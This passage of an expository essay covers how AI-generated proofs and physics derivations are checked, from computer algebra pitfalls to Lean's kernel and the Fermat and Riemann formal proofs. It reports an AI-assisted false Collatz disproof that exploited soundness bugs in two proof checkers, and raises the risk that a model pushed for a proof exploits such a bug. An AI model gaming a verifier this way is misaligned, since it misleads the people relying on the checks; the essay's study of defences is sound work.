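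False alarms do little harm if they are specific. Castillo-Ramirez points out that a mathematician can check in minutes a claim that a lemma fails for n = 2, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. Trusting a clean report is more dangerous. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude and GPT models found no errors in an early draft. OSVerify, a checking system that runs on top of such models, then found an error that affected three places and suggested repairs. In another manuscript, OSVerify found an error that broke the proof, after GPT-6 Pro had repaired it and three further AI reviews had found no fault. OSVerify also checked eleven preprints from OpenAI and found a nontrivial mistake in each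 that the company's internal review had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions survived revision.

Repeated checks help only to the extent that their errors are independent. Feynman's explanation of the Karplus-Kroll error applies to language models too: Litvak found a large gain from pooling different systems but none from running the same model three times.

### The audit of OpenAI's ten proofs

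*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) collects 18 assessments by human experts of the ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026. No confirmed error in a main result remains in these assessments. Sienicki and Sienicki organized the project and wrote some of the reviews themselves, and they caution that the 18 documents do not represent 18 independent reviewers. Three of the ten results have only one assessment.

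The reviewers also checked the results to very different depths. One reviewer of the first result recalculated a central constant, ½ log₂(2π/e) ≈ 0.6044, and found it correct, but did not rederive all the estimates behind it. The eighth result, on Ehrhart's volume conjecture in geometry, drew the most serious reservations. One reviewer asked for minor changes, while the other found no errors but asked for a major revision because several analytic passages were too compressed to check. Lean had accepted a formal proof of this result, so the reservation is mainly about whether people can follow the written argument.

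For the sixth result, on quantum games played many times in parallel, the reviewers made the mistake. An early audit reported that a condition in a lemma was reversed, and there seemed to be a counterexample. The manuscript's formula used a bar over a symbol to mark the probability of failure. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the formula appeared to use the probability of success. The auditors withdrew the objection after checking the typeset page. Authors who used Google's tool also reported trouble with PDF extraction, so the same corrupted formula can mislead both human and AI reviewers.

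### Errors that use brings to light

Many scientists accept the weaknesses of refereeing because they expect later work to expose any error that matters. The ten OpenAI results give this view some support. Within weeks, other mathematicians had built new examples from the third result, a construction in group theory. A separate paper confirmed that Connes's rigidity conjecture is false, as the fourth result implies, though it did not reproduce OpenAI's stronger theorem. A follow-up paper to the seventh result, which concerns how hard it is to find the nearest point in a lattice, proved a stronger theorem. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that this theorem implies OpenAI's conclusion if the definitions and assumptions match. The conclusion would then no longer depend on OpenAI's own proof.

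But these are famous problems. Most of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October will not attract as much attention, and they have to compete for it with ordinary papers. Jayaram and colleagues estimate that submissions to three leading AI conferences will rise from 45,354 in 2025 to 73,883 in 2026. Errors in obscure results are also more likely to do harm now that those results are easier to find, because a language model can search the whole literature for a lemma and build on it without knowing that specialists distrust it.

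Use is also a slow way to find errors, even in important results. The electron's magnetic moment was one of the main tests of quantum electrodynamics, but the wrong coefficient stood for seven years, until a better measurement conflicted with it. Pure mathematics has no such measurements. Using a result also tests its conclusion more than its proof, so a true theorem with a faulty proof, such as Castillo-Ramirez's appears to be, may never cause problems for those who use it.

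The missing assumptions in the Annals papers are especially likely to go unnoticed, because an expert supplies a trivial condition without thinking about it. A proof assistant cannot do this, which is one reason formalization has exposed errors in published work, including a paper on the two-Higgs-doublet model in particle physics.

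## What can computer algebra check?

Much of a derivation consists of claims that one expression equals another. A scientist can test such a claim by typing both into a computer algebra system, which takes seconds and needs no formal library. The grading program that rejected a correct rope tension in the Yale audit could have avoided its mistake by using such a system to subtract one form of the answer from the other and simplify the difference, which is zero.

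### Testing whether two expressions are equal

A computer algebra system can always determine whether two polynomials are equal. It multiplies out every bracket, collects like terms and puts them in a fixed order. The result is the polynomial's normal form, and two polynomials are equal exactly when their normal forms are identical. Fractions of polynomials are almost as easy, because a/b equals c/d when ad − bc is the zero polynomial.

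Multiplying out can take too long, however. The product (x₁ + y₁)(x₂ + y₂)…(x₃₀ + y₃₀) fits on one line, but it expands into 2³⁰ terms, more than a billion. A faster test is to replace the variables with random numbers and compare the values of the two sides. If the values differ, the expressions are certainly not equal. If they agree, it may be by luck, but for polynomials the Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits how likely that is. Suppose the difference between the two sides is not the zero polynomial and has total degree d, the largest sum of exponents in any term. If one picks each variable independently and uniformly from a finite set S, then

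probability of agreement by luck ≤ d/|S|,

where |S| is the number of elements in S. With one variable the reason is simple, since a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. For degree 30 and whole numbers from 1 to a million, the chance is at most 3 in 100,000. A second test with fresh numbers brings it below one in a billion. The arithmetic has to be exact, since rounding can make equal values look different or different values look equal.

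The lemma does not cover other functions. For example, sin(πx) is zero at every whole number, so a test that uses only whole numbers cannot distinguish it from zero. In 1968 Daniel Richardson studied expressions built from x, the rational numbers, π and ln 2 by adding, subtracting, multiplying and applying the sine, exponential and absolute-value functions. He proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such expression, whether it is zero for all real x.

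Computer algebra systems rely on rules of thumb to check whether two expressions are equal. They apply known identities, such as sin²x + cos²x = 1, to try to reduce the difference between the expressions to zero. If this fails, the expressions may still be equal.

In *Comparative Verification of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions*, Greiner-Petter, Cohl and colleagues (2022) measured how often computer algebra could confirm published formulas. The library is a reference collection maintained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and its editors have proofread it for years. After setting aside approximations and other formulas that their method could not test, the team had 6,623 test cases, of which they translated 4,713 for Mathematica. Mathematica reduced the difference between a formula's two sides to zero in 26.2 per cent of these. Maple, a rival system, did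 so in 26.3 per cent of 4,114 cases.

The team then tested the remaining formulas numerically, combining up to ten values for each variable. In Mathematica, another 784 passed and 1,784 failed. Most of the formulas that failed were correct, but the program had tested them with values they do not cover.

### Domains and branch cuts

A short identity shows how this happens. Suppose a derivation claims that

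arctan x + arctan(1/x) = π/2,

where arctan y is the angle between −π/2 and π/2 whose tangent is y. A natural check is to differentiate. The first term gives 1/(1 + x²) and the second gives −1/(1 + x²), so the left side has derivative zero, like the constant on the right. At x = 1 the left side is π/4 + π/4 = π/2, which seems to settle the matter. But at x = −1 it is −π/4 − π/4 = −π/2.

The expression arctan(x) + arctan(1/x) has derivative zero wherever it is defined, but a zero derivative guarantees a constant value only on an unbroken interval, and 1/x is undefined at x = 0. The sum is π/2 for every positive x and −π/2 for every negative x. The identity arctan(x) + arctan(1/x) = π/2 is therefore correct if its domain, the set of values for which someone claims it, contains only positive numbers. A physicist for whom x is a ratio of two masses would never see it fail, and a random test that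 used only positive numbers would not detect a problem. If x is a ratio of two electric charges, it can be negative, and the identity then fails.

Computer algebra systems also differ in how they define some functions. Infinitely many angles, spaced π apart, have a cotangent of −1/2, and a system has to choose one as the value of arccot(−1/2). Greiner-Petter and colleagues point out that Maple returns about 2.03 and Mathematica about −1.11. Both follow their documentation, but the textbook identity arctan x + arccot x = π/2 holds for all real x in Maple and fails for negative x in Mathematica, where arccot x equals arctan(1/x).

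Such choices are unavoidable with complex numbers. Every complex number except zero has two square roots, and a system that returns only one of them has to switch from one to the other somewhere. The line along which the value jumps is called a branch cut, and for the square root it usually runs along the negative real numbers. With that choice, √(1/z) equals 1/√z everywhere except on the cut. At z = −1, for example, √(1/z) is i but 1/√z is −i. Random testing is of little use here, because a randomly chosen complex number almost never lies on the cut.

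The remedy is to tell the system which values are allowed, and Maple and Mathematica both accept assumptions such as x > 0. But Greiner-Petter and colleagues found that adding more assumptions reduced the number of formulas the systems could simplify. Someone also has to know the conditions, which in the library were often in the surrounding text, where the translation program could not use them. In a physics paper, they may not be written down at all.

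### Step-by-step checks of AI derivations

Language models can now write the commands for such checks. *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this to choose among competing solutions to TPBench problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro first wrote 50 solutions to each problem. A program compared the final formulas at five test inputs and kept one solution for each distinct answer. An agent running on the same model then split each remaining solution into steps, about eight on average. For 83 per cent of the steps, it wrote a short SymPy script, ran it and compared the output with the result in the solution. The agent judged each solution ten times, and the one with the best average was chosen. The model broke ties by comparing solutions in pairs.

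On the 11 hardest problems, this procedure selected a correct answer six times. Choosing the most common answer worked four times, and asking the model to grade the solutions without SymPy worked three times. For four of the problems, none of the 50 solutions was correct, so even a perfect checker would have scored only seven. On 14 somewhat easier problems, the most common answer was right 11 times and the SymPy procedure ten times. The procedure did help an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on those 14 problems, raising its score from five to eight.

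These numbers are small, and it is unclear how much SymPy itself contributed, because the agent also reread every step, which the simple grading did not do. Newer models may need the help less, since computer algebra gave Skepthical no advantage over GPT-5.5 in finding planted mathematical errors.

The checks caught errors that are easy to miss. In a problem about how galaxies trace dark matter, the agent recalculated an integral and found that a solution was wrong by a factor of σ, the width of the distribution. According to Gao and colleagues, SymPy can verify algebra with polynomials and fractions, ordinary derivatives and integrals, and residues (a tool for complex integrals), but it can verify approximations and limits only in part. SymPy cannot handle general calculations with the tensors of general relativity or the path integrals of quantum field theory, and the agent sometimes marked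 down correct solutions because it could not verify such steps. Krippendorf and colleagues write that formal physics would also benefit from specialized tools in areas such as tensor indices and asymptotic expansions.

A more basic limit is that computer algebra checks equations but not the reasoning between them. In Schwartz's faulty maximum, for example, the values are correct, and a computer algebra system would confirm them. The mistake is the inference from the numerator to the whole fraction, which a program that tests only equations would miss. The agent in Gao's experiment was also supposed to judge the logic, but it depended on the language model to do so.

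Translation can go wrong as well. Greiner-Petter and colleagues' program read a formula equating the second derivative of f with the derivative of its first derivative, but treated f as a plain variable instead of a function of x. Both sides then became zero, and Mathematica confirmed that 0 = 0. The formula is true, but this test would have passed many false ones too.

### Errors in the systems themselves

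A system can also give wrong answers to routine problems. In *The Misfortunes of a Trio of Mathematicians Using Computer Algebra Systems*, Durán, Pérez and Varona (2014) were looking for counterexamples to some of their conjectures about determinants, which are numbers calculated from a square table of entries. They used only whole numbers, so rounding could not cause errors. One of them found counterexamples with Mathematica, but another found with Maple that they were not counterexamples. The three began to suspect Mathematica when it also produced "counterexamples" to a theorem proved in 1961 and gave different answers when they repeated the same calculation.

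They then built a simpler test, a 14 × 14 matrix with very large entries. Mathematica first gave its determinant as −3.26 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸ and then as −8.16 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸. The correct value is about 1.95 × 10⁹⁷⁶², so both answers had the wrong sign and were more than a million times too large in magnitude. The three mathematicians reported the problem in October 2013. Daniel Lichtblau, a developer at Mathematica's maker, Wolfram Research, later explained in an online discussion of the article that there had been two bugs. The first, a typo in the code, had hidden the second, which the company fixed at the end of 2014.

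Durán and colleagues advise researchers to repeat important calculations in at least two systems. This would have exposed the determinant bug, but it does not catch every error. In one of their own examples, Mathematica and Maple both gave zero for the integral of |e^(2πix) + e^(2πiy)| over x and y from 0 to 1. The integral cannot be zero, because the integrand is positive almost everywhere, and its correct value is 4/π.

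Wrong integrals are harder to eliminate than wrong determinants. Mathematica returned a complex number for another integral whose integrand is real and positive. According to Lichtblau, it had found an antiderivative, looked for breaks between the endpoints, missed one and subtracted the endpoint values. The same mistake can give a negative area for a positive curve. For example, −arctan(1/x) has derivative 1/(1 + x²) except at x = 0, where it jumps. Subtracting its value at −1 from its value at 1 gives −π/2 for the area under 1/(1 + x²), but the true area is π/2. The developers made Mathematica return the faulty integral unevaluated, but it then also stopped solving closely related integrals that it had been getting right.

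Comparing software with a trusted reference work can expose errors in either. Greiner-Petter and colleagues found that Maple 2016 simplified the nth derivative of e^(z²) erfc(z) to zero, where erfc is a function related to the bell curve. For n = 0 this would make the function itself zero, but it equals 1 at z = 0. An earlier round of the project had found a wrong sign in one of the reference library's formulas for a Legendre function. The printed handbook had the same mistake, and the editors corrected the online version in 2017.

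### A wrong sign in the muon's magnetic moment

The most consequential error of this sort in physics, a wrong sign that the Marseille group found in the calculation of the muon's magnetic moment, did not involve a bug. The muon is a heavier relative of the electron, and like the electron's, its moment is slightly larger than Dirac's theory predicts. A small part of the difference comes from light-by-light scattering, in which photons around the muon scatter off each other via strongly interacting particles. Of these particles, the neutral pion contributes most.

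*Hadronic Light-by-light Scattering Contribution to Muon g-2* (Hayakawa, Kinoshita and Sanda, 1996) gives that contribution a negative sign. The pion's share was −55.60 × 10⁻¹¹, as a fraction of the Dirac value. Two other groups also obtained a negative result. With these numbers, the theoretical prediction differed from a measurement at Brookhaven National Laboratory by 2.6 standard deviations, a gap that can be a sign of unknown particles. Then Knecht and Nyffeler (2001), in *Hadronic light-by-light corrections to the muon g-2*, found a contribution of about the same size but positive. When they used the earlier groups' model of the pion, they reproduced the old number exactly, apart from the sign.

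To find the cause, Hayakawa and Kinoshita repeated their calculation and got −55.60 again, as they report in *Comment on the sign of the pseudoscalar pole contribution* (2001). They then ran their own integration program on Knecht and Nyffeler's formulas and got +55.60. Both groups had therefore integrated correctly, and the difference in sign had to come from the algebra before the integration. Hayakawa and Kinoshita had done this algebra with FORM, the system for very large expressions, while Knecht and Nyffeler had used another program, REDUCE.

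The algebra involves the ε-tensor, a table of numbers with four indices, each of which stands for time or one of the three directions of space. An entry is 0 if any two indices are the same, and otherwise +1 or −1, depending on their order. Four different indices can be ordered in 24 ways, so 24 entries are not zero. A simple test is to multiply each entry by itself, include a sign factor for each index, and add up the results. In special relativity, each time index contributes a factor of +1 and each space index a factor of −1. Each of the 24 nonzero terms has one time index and three space indices, so it equals (+1)(−1)³ = −1, and the total is −24.

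REDUCE gave −24 and FORM gave +24. The convention for FORM's built-in ε-tensor does not include the signs of the spacetime metric, but the two physicists had assumed that the signs they declared would apply to it. When they replaced the product of two ε-tensors with an explicit formula for the relativistic metric, the pion's contribution became +55.60 × 10⁻¹¹. The change of 111 × 10⁻¹¹ was almost three times the accuracy expected of the Brookhaven experiment. The total light-by-light contribution became (89.6 ± 15.4) × 10⁻¹¹, and the gap between theory and measurement shrank from 2.6 to 1.6 standard deviations.

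Before they found the cause, Hayakawa and Kinoshita had checked their result by extracting the magnetic moment with several different formulas. All gave the same sign, but they had evaluated every one with FORM. Kinoshita had also used FORM successfully for other corrections to the moments of the electron and the muon. A 1985 calculation had given the pion's contribution the right sign, but only because a second sign error happened to cancel the same problem with the ε-tensor. When the physicists corrected the second error in the 1990s, the final answer became wrong.

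### Certificates

A proof assistant can use a computer algebra system without trusting it. Many answers are hard to find but easy to check, so the algebra system can search for the answer and the proof assistant need only verify it. *A Formal Proof of the Irrationality of ζ(3)* (2019) credits this "skeptic's approach" to John Harrison and Laurent Théry, who introduced it in 1998 by connecting Maple to the proof assistant HOL. The information that makes an answer easy to check is called a certificate.

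A factorization is its own certificate. A computer algebra system might report that

x⁴ + 4 = (x² + 2x + 2)(x² − 2x + 2).

Finding the two factors takes ingenuity or a good algorithm, but the proof assistant can confirm them just by multiplying them out. To check an antiderivative, it differentiates. If the system proposes x ln x − x as an antiderivative of ln x, the derivative is ln x + 1 − 1, which equals ln x for positive x. For a determinant, a suitable certificate is a factorization of the matrix into two triangular ones, whose determinants are the products of their diagonal entries. Most matrices have such a factorization, and the proof assistant would catch a wrong one by multiplying the two factors.

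When a proof assistant checks the algebra system's output, a bug in that system can waste time but cannot produce a false theorem. The check also exposes missing conditions. To calculate an area from an antiderivative, the proof assistant requires a proof that the antiderivative has no break between the endpoints. No such proof exists for −arctan(1/x) between −1 and 1, because the function has a break at 0, so the proof assistant would reject the false area of −π/2.

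*A bi-directional extensible interface between Lean and Mathematica* (2021) describes a link that works on the same principle. It also lists projects that rely more on the algebra system being correct, including one that enters Mathematica's results into a proof assistant as axioms, which the software accepts without proof. This approach needs no certificates, but a single error like the false determinants could then underlie any number of "proved" results.

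Some answers don't come with a convenient certificate. Multiplying out the factors of x⁴ + 4 confirms that they are factors, but not that they cannot be split further. Substituting solutions into an equation shows that each one works, but showing that the list is complete takes a separate argument. The size of the expressions is another obstacle. The proof about ζ(3), the constant in the formula for the electron's magnetic moment, uses computer algebra to find recurrences, which are rules for calculating each term of a sequence from earlier ones. The 2019 paper on ζ(3) reports that proof assistants were not yet equipped to manipulate the large expressions that came with these recurrences, even those that are small or moderate by the standards of computer algebra.

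Certificates also don't show whether the two programs define their symbols the same way. A proof assistant would have rejected FORM's +24 if its library defined the ε-tensor and its products with the signs used in special relativity, but it would have accepted the wrong sign if someone had copied FORM's convention into the library.

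## What does a proof assistant guarantee?

A proof assistant can expose errors in a computer algebra system, but it is also a program, and Lean has had serious bugs. Lean's main defence is to leave the final check to its kernel, which only has to verify that the pieces of a finished proof fit together.

### How the kernel checks a proof

In Lean, every object has a type. The number 2.5 has type ℝ, and a particle in the kinetic-energy example has type `Particle`. Krippendorf and colleagues explain that statements are also types, and an object of type 0 < m is a proof that m is positive. A proof that P implies Q is a function that takes a proof of P and returns a proof of Q.

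A short argument from mechanics shows what the kernel does with such objects. Let P stand for "no force acts on the particle", Q for "its acceleration is zero" and R for "its velocity is constant". Given a proof f that P implies Q, a proof g that Q implies R, and a proof h of P, one can prove R:

```
theorem constant_velocity (P Q R : Prop)
    (f : P → Q) (g : Q → R) (h : P) : R := by
  apply g
  apply f
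  exact h
```

The proof consists of three tactics and works backwards from the goal, R. Since g turns a proof of Q into a proof of R, `apply g` changes the goal to Q. Likewise, `apply f` changes the goal to P, and `exact h` supplies the proof of P. Lean assembles a single proof term, `g (f h)`, from these commands.

The kernel checks this term from the inside out. Since h is a proof of P and f takes a proof of P, f h is a proof of Q. Applying g to that gives a proof of R, as the theorem requires. If someone skipped the middle step and submitted g h, the kernel would reject it, because g takes a proof of Q and h is a proof of P.

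Longer proofs work the same way but have many more pieces. The theorem about kinetic energy, for example, is a function that takes any particle and returns a proof that its energy is not negative.

An unreliable AI can write the proof because the proof assistant checks only the finished term, and a term with a gap has the wrong type.

### What remains to be trusted

Lean's logic could in principle be inconsistent. It comes from type theory, whereas most mathematicians learn set theory as their foundation. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) offers them reassurance by citing a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates each kind of system into the other. The set theory has to be slightly stronger than the standard version, ZFC, because it needs inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist.

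Earlier work had shown that Lean's type theory is consistent if and only if ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove that the same statements of second-order arithmetic, the language of whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, are also provable in both systems. A contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore mean that this set theory is inconsistent too. A programming mistake in the kernel is much more likely to produce false theorems.

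Axioms need separate review because the kernel does not check whether they are true. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal, as they do with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. The third is a form of the axiom of choice, which picks an element from any non-empty collection. Users can declare further axioms, including physical assumptions, but one that contradicts the others would make every statement provable. The command `#print axioms` lists all the axioms on which a theorem depends.

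The same command reveals unfinished proofs. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, which closes any goal so that an author can work on other parts first. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) uses it to "prove" that 2 = 2, but it would also work for 2 = 3. Lean compiles such a file with a warning, and the command lists the placeholder among the theorem's axioms.

Lean code can also run programs while it compiles, so anyone who checks code from a stranger or an AI system has to make sure that the kernel checked the proof and that nothing altered the library during compilation. Someone also has to read the theorem statement to check that it expresses the intended claim.

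### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, turned these concerns into four questions in the Xena post on OpenAI's 722 papers. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* lists them all:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

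Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem to show how a statement can go wrong. It claims that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean compiles the statement anyway, because a statement can be well formed without being true. Anyone who tried to prove the theorem would quickly discover this mistake. A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) stresses that an accepted proof also doesn't show that the argument in the accompanying paper is correct, since the AI may have changed the argument while translating it.

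Compiling the code shows that Lean accepts every file without errors, but the code may still not prove the right theorem. It might contain a `sorry` or an extra axiom, or give a familiar name to an unfamiliar definition. Lean's developers recommend checking for these problems with a tool called Comparator. Someone writes a short reference file that contains only the statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and imports nothing except Mathlib. Comparator then checks that the submitted theorem is exactly this statement, that its proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. To find out what the theorem means, a reader can read the reference file instead of the submitted code.

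Buzzard notes that nobody had yet answered all four questions for many of OpenAI's papers, though he has no reason to expect failures. Artificial Wasteland, a website written by an AI model, used the same questions to check the 26 Lean files behind its pages. Two files no longer compiled under the newest release of Lean. Eight theorems now depended on the axiom of choice, although their pages stated that they did not. The files had not changed, but the new release used a different proof of a routine fact about whole numbers. The theorems were still correct, and a few added lines fixed the problem.

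Six kernels accepted all 26 Lean files once the two broken ones had been repaired. The website's statements had more problems. In thirteen places they claimed more than the files proved, and twenty smaller discrepancies still had to be corrected. AI agents compared the statements with the files, so they may have missed other discrepancies.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Buzzard's question about kernel bugs is based on a real case. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise multiply it by three and add one. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" in Lean. It contained no `sorry`, and the official kernel accepted it.

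*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, traces the fault to a missing check in the kernel's code for one complicated kind of type definition. Lean's logic forbids the false step, but the kernel did not enforce this rule. Mathematicians call this a soundness bug because it lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. Three days after Kumar's publication, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers produced a fix within an hour and released corrected versions.

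De Moura reports no genuine result that depended on the bug, although the postmortem does not mention a systematic recheck of older proofs. An honest proof was very unlikely to trigger the bug because Lean's front end, which translates what users type into proof terms, performs the missing check itself. Only a program that bypassed the front end could exploit the bug. De Moura rejects banning such programs because the kernel is supposed to withstand a faulty or hostile front end, and an attacker could alter the compiled files directly anyway.

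More worrying, the disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. Nanoda had a bug unrelated to the one in Lean's kernel, and the disproof exploited both. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before the report on Lean's kernel, but Kumar had used an older version. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

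According to the release notes of Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin had found another soundness bug a few days earlier with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's notes warn that the Collatz bug worked even against Comparator, which Hulin's bug did not affect. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity and found further mistakes, which the developers fixed. Lean's list of later fixes includes one for a false proof that nanoda had also accepted.

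### Do independent checkers help?

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that a second checker is worthwhile. Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, favours an older design in which only the kernel can create theorems, so the system never has to store whole proofs. Storing them takes a lot of memory, and the main benefit is that another program can recheck them. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that the kernel had accepted, and nanoda had just failed to catch this one. He admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

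De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, weakens this objection because nanoda caught all the other mistakes that Selsam's search had turned up. But those were test cases from a deliberate search for bugs, so they show that a second checker can catch such errors but not how often it would matter in practice. Paulson's argument also leaves out that outsiders can check stored proofs without running any of the code that produced them, which is valuable when that code comes from an AI system.

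A second checker adds more assurance the more independent it is of the first. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had copied that part of the design. His main aim with lean4lean, however, is to prove that the checker follows Lean's rules. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that this work had already exposed one soundness bug. The proof did not yet cover the part of the kernel with the Collatz bug, but de Moura expects that finishing it would have revealed the mistake.

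Lean has since gained con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under the close supervision of Lean developer Joachim Breitner (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and proofs, set theory contains a model in which all of them hold. If that set theory is consistent, con-leche cannot accept a contradiction. This guarantee covers errors in Lean's logic as well as programming mistakes in the checker. Con-leche has also checked all of Mathlib, which is good evidence that the library does not depend on the Collatz bug.

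Some trust is still necessary. The official kernel checked con-leche's own proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have hidden an error in the proof. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could also be faulty. To reduce this second risk, Breitner used AI to translate the checker into another language, Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would then go unnoticed only if both languages' compilers had it. The command `lake check --paranoid` now checks a project with the official kernel and four others.

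These defences guard against a threat that nobody has yet seen outside deliberate tests. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. But models have become very good at finding such bugs, and a model pushed to produce a proof might find it easier to exploit one than to do the mathematics.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

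On 4 September 2026 Anthropic released a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its AI had produced in 11 days. The proof has more than 13 million lines. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines.

Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine the code. He isolated it from the rest of his computer in case it did something harmful, tried to compile it and soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could not vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He reports in the Xena Project's *FLT* (2026) that even there, compiling the code took nearly 20 times as long as compiling all of Mathlib. The code compiled, and Comparator confirmed the theorem.

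The main argument in the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem works only for prime exponents of 17 or more. An earlier formal proof covers the smaller odd primes, because it deals with all "regular" primes and the first irregular one is 37. Buzzard was already 99.9 per cent sure of the theorem, and the formal proof follows the published argument, so he thinks it adds almost nothing new to mathematics. He sees the achievement as showing that AI can now formalize thousands of pages of research literature in days.

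### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis was a harder test because it had no previously accepted proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof in 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months.

The statement, by contrast, takes two lines and was already in Mathlib. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Every zero except −2, −4, −6 and so on must have real part ½. The definition also excludes the point 1, where the function has no finite value in ordinary mathematics but Lean has to assign it one. Number theorists had examined this definition long before anyone had a proof.

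Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran checks on the day of the release and reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems use only the three standard axioms. The Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte, so nobody had tampered with the definitions. The finished proof, without the code that generated it, takes up 61.6 gigabytes. Nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes and con-leche in a little over three minutes, both on large machines.

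Lean4lean initially stopped on five files because they exceeded its default limit on computing steps, but it accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron gave no verdict because they did not support one of the definitions in the proof. Neither problem was a rejection of the proof, but both show that independent checkers need maintenance as proofs grow and Lean changes.

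A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, going through Buzzard's four questions. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Comparator and a similar function in con-leche both confirmed that the theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several kernels accepted the exported proof, including the official one and checkers from outside groups. Because all of them worked on exported data, malicious code in the original files could not have affected the result.

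Mathematicians still have to understand the proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that helps explain its new ideas. In Proofs and Prompts, Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean but regards that belief as an appeal to authority until he has studied the argument himself.

The size of such proofs may soon become a problem for the checkers. De Moura mentions one Lean project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. He warns that the present method of exporting a whole proof and checking it again will not work at that size.

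The community could certify the Riemann hypothesis in a day partly because Mathlib already had a trusted definition of everything in the statement. A recent AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem of algebra, lacked this advantage because the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. These include definitions of the sporadic groups, which are the exceptional cases in the classification. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

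## How much of science is in the formal libraries?

When Mathlib lacks the definitions that a theorem needs, even stating the theorem can take a lot of work. The Xena post on OpenAI's papers mentions a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem about shapes defined by polynomial equations. The statement alone relies on over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. One missing piece was the cycle class map, which relates smaller shapes inside a larger one to the larger one's topology.

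The file that states the classification of finite simple groups imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, including the 5,600 lines of definitions that nobody is known to have checked. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof succeeded. This is a good test for some mistakes, such as a wrongly defined sporadic group, since the real group would then probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But it would not catch an entry that was too broad, because the list would still contain every simple group.

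Anyone who wants to verify a physics derivation has to do the same extra work for each missing definition. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) calls theoretical physics "among the most depleted regions of the library".

### What Mathlib has and lacks

On 24 September 2026, Mathlib contained 137,019 definitions and 289,120 theorems from 772 contributors, according to Krippendorf and colleagues. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026) notes that Mathlib covers large parts of the undergraduate mathematics curriculum. In *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), Taylor gives Mathlib's body of checked results as the main reason for using Lean to verify research papers.

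No one seems to have published a survey of the mathematics that physicists need and Mathlib lacks. The best evidence comes from projects that had to build the missing parts.

Partial differential equations, which describe fluids, fields and plasmas, are one of the areas that the formal libraries cover thinly. Bedrossian (2026), in *Formalization of Landau damping in the Vlasov–Poisson equations in Lean*, writes that people generally consider analysis hard to formalize in Lean, especially partial differential equations, but used AI agents to formalize a major theorem by Mouhot and Villani on how electric waves in a plasma die away without collisions. Other recent projects cover materials with a random structure and OpenAI's proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations can blow up in finite time. Difficult theorems about such equations can therefore be formalized, but each project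 may have to supply much of its own groundwork.

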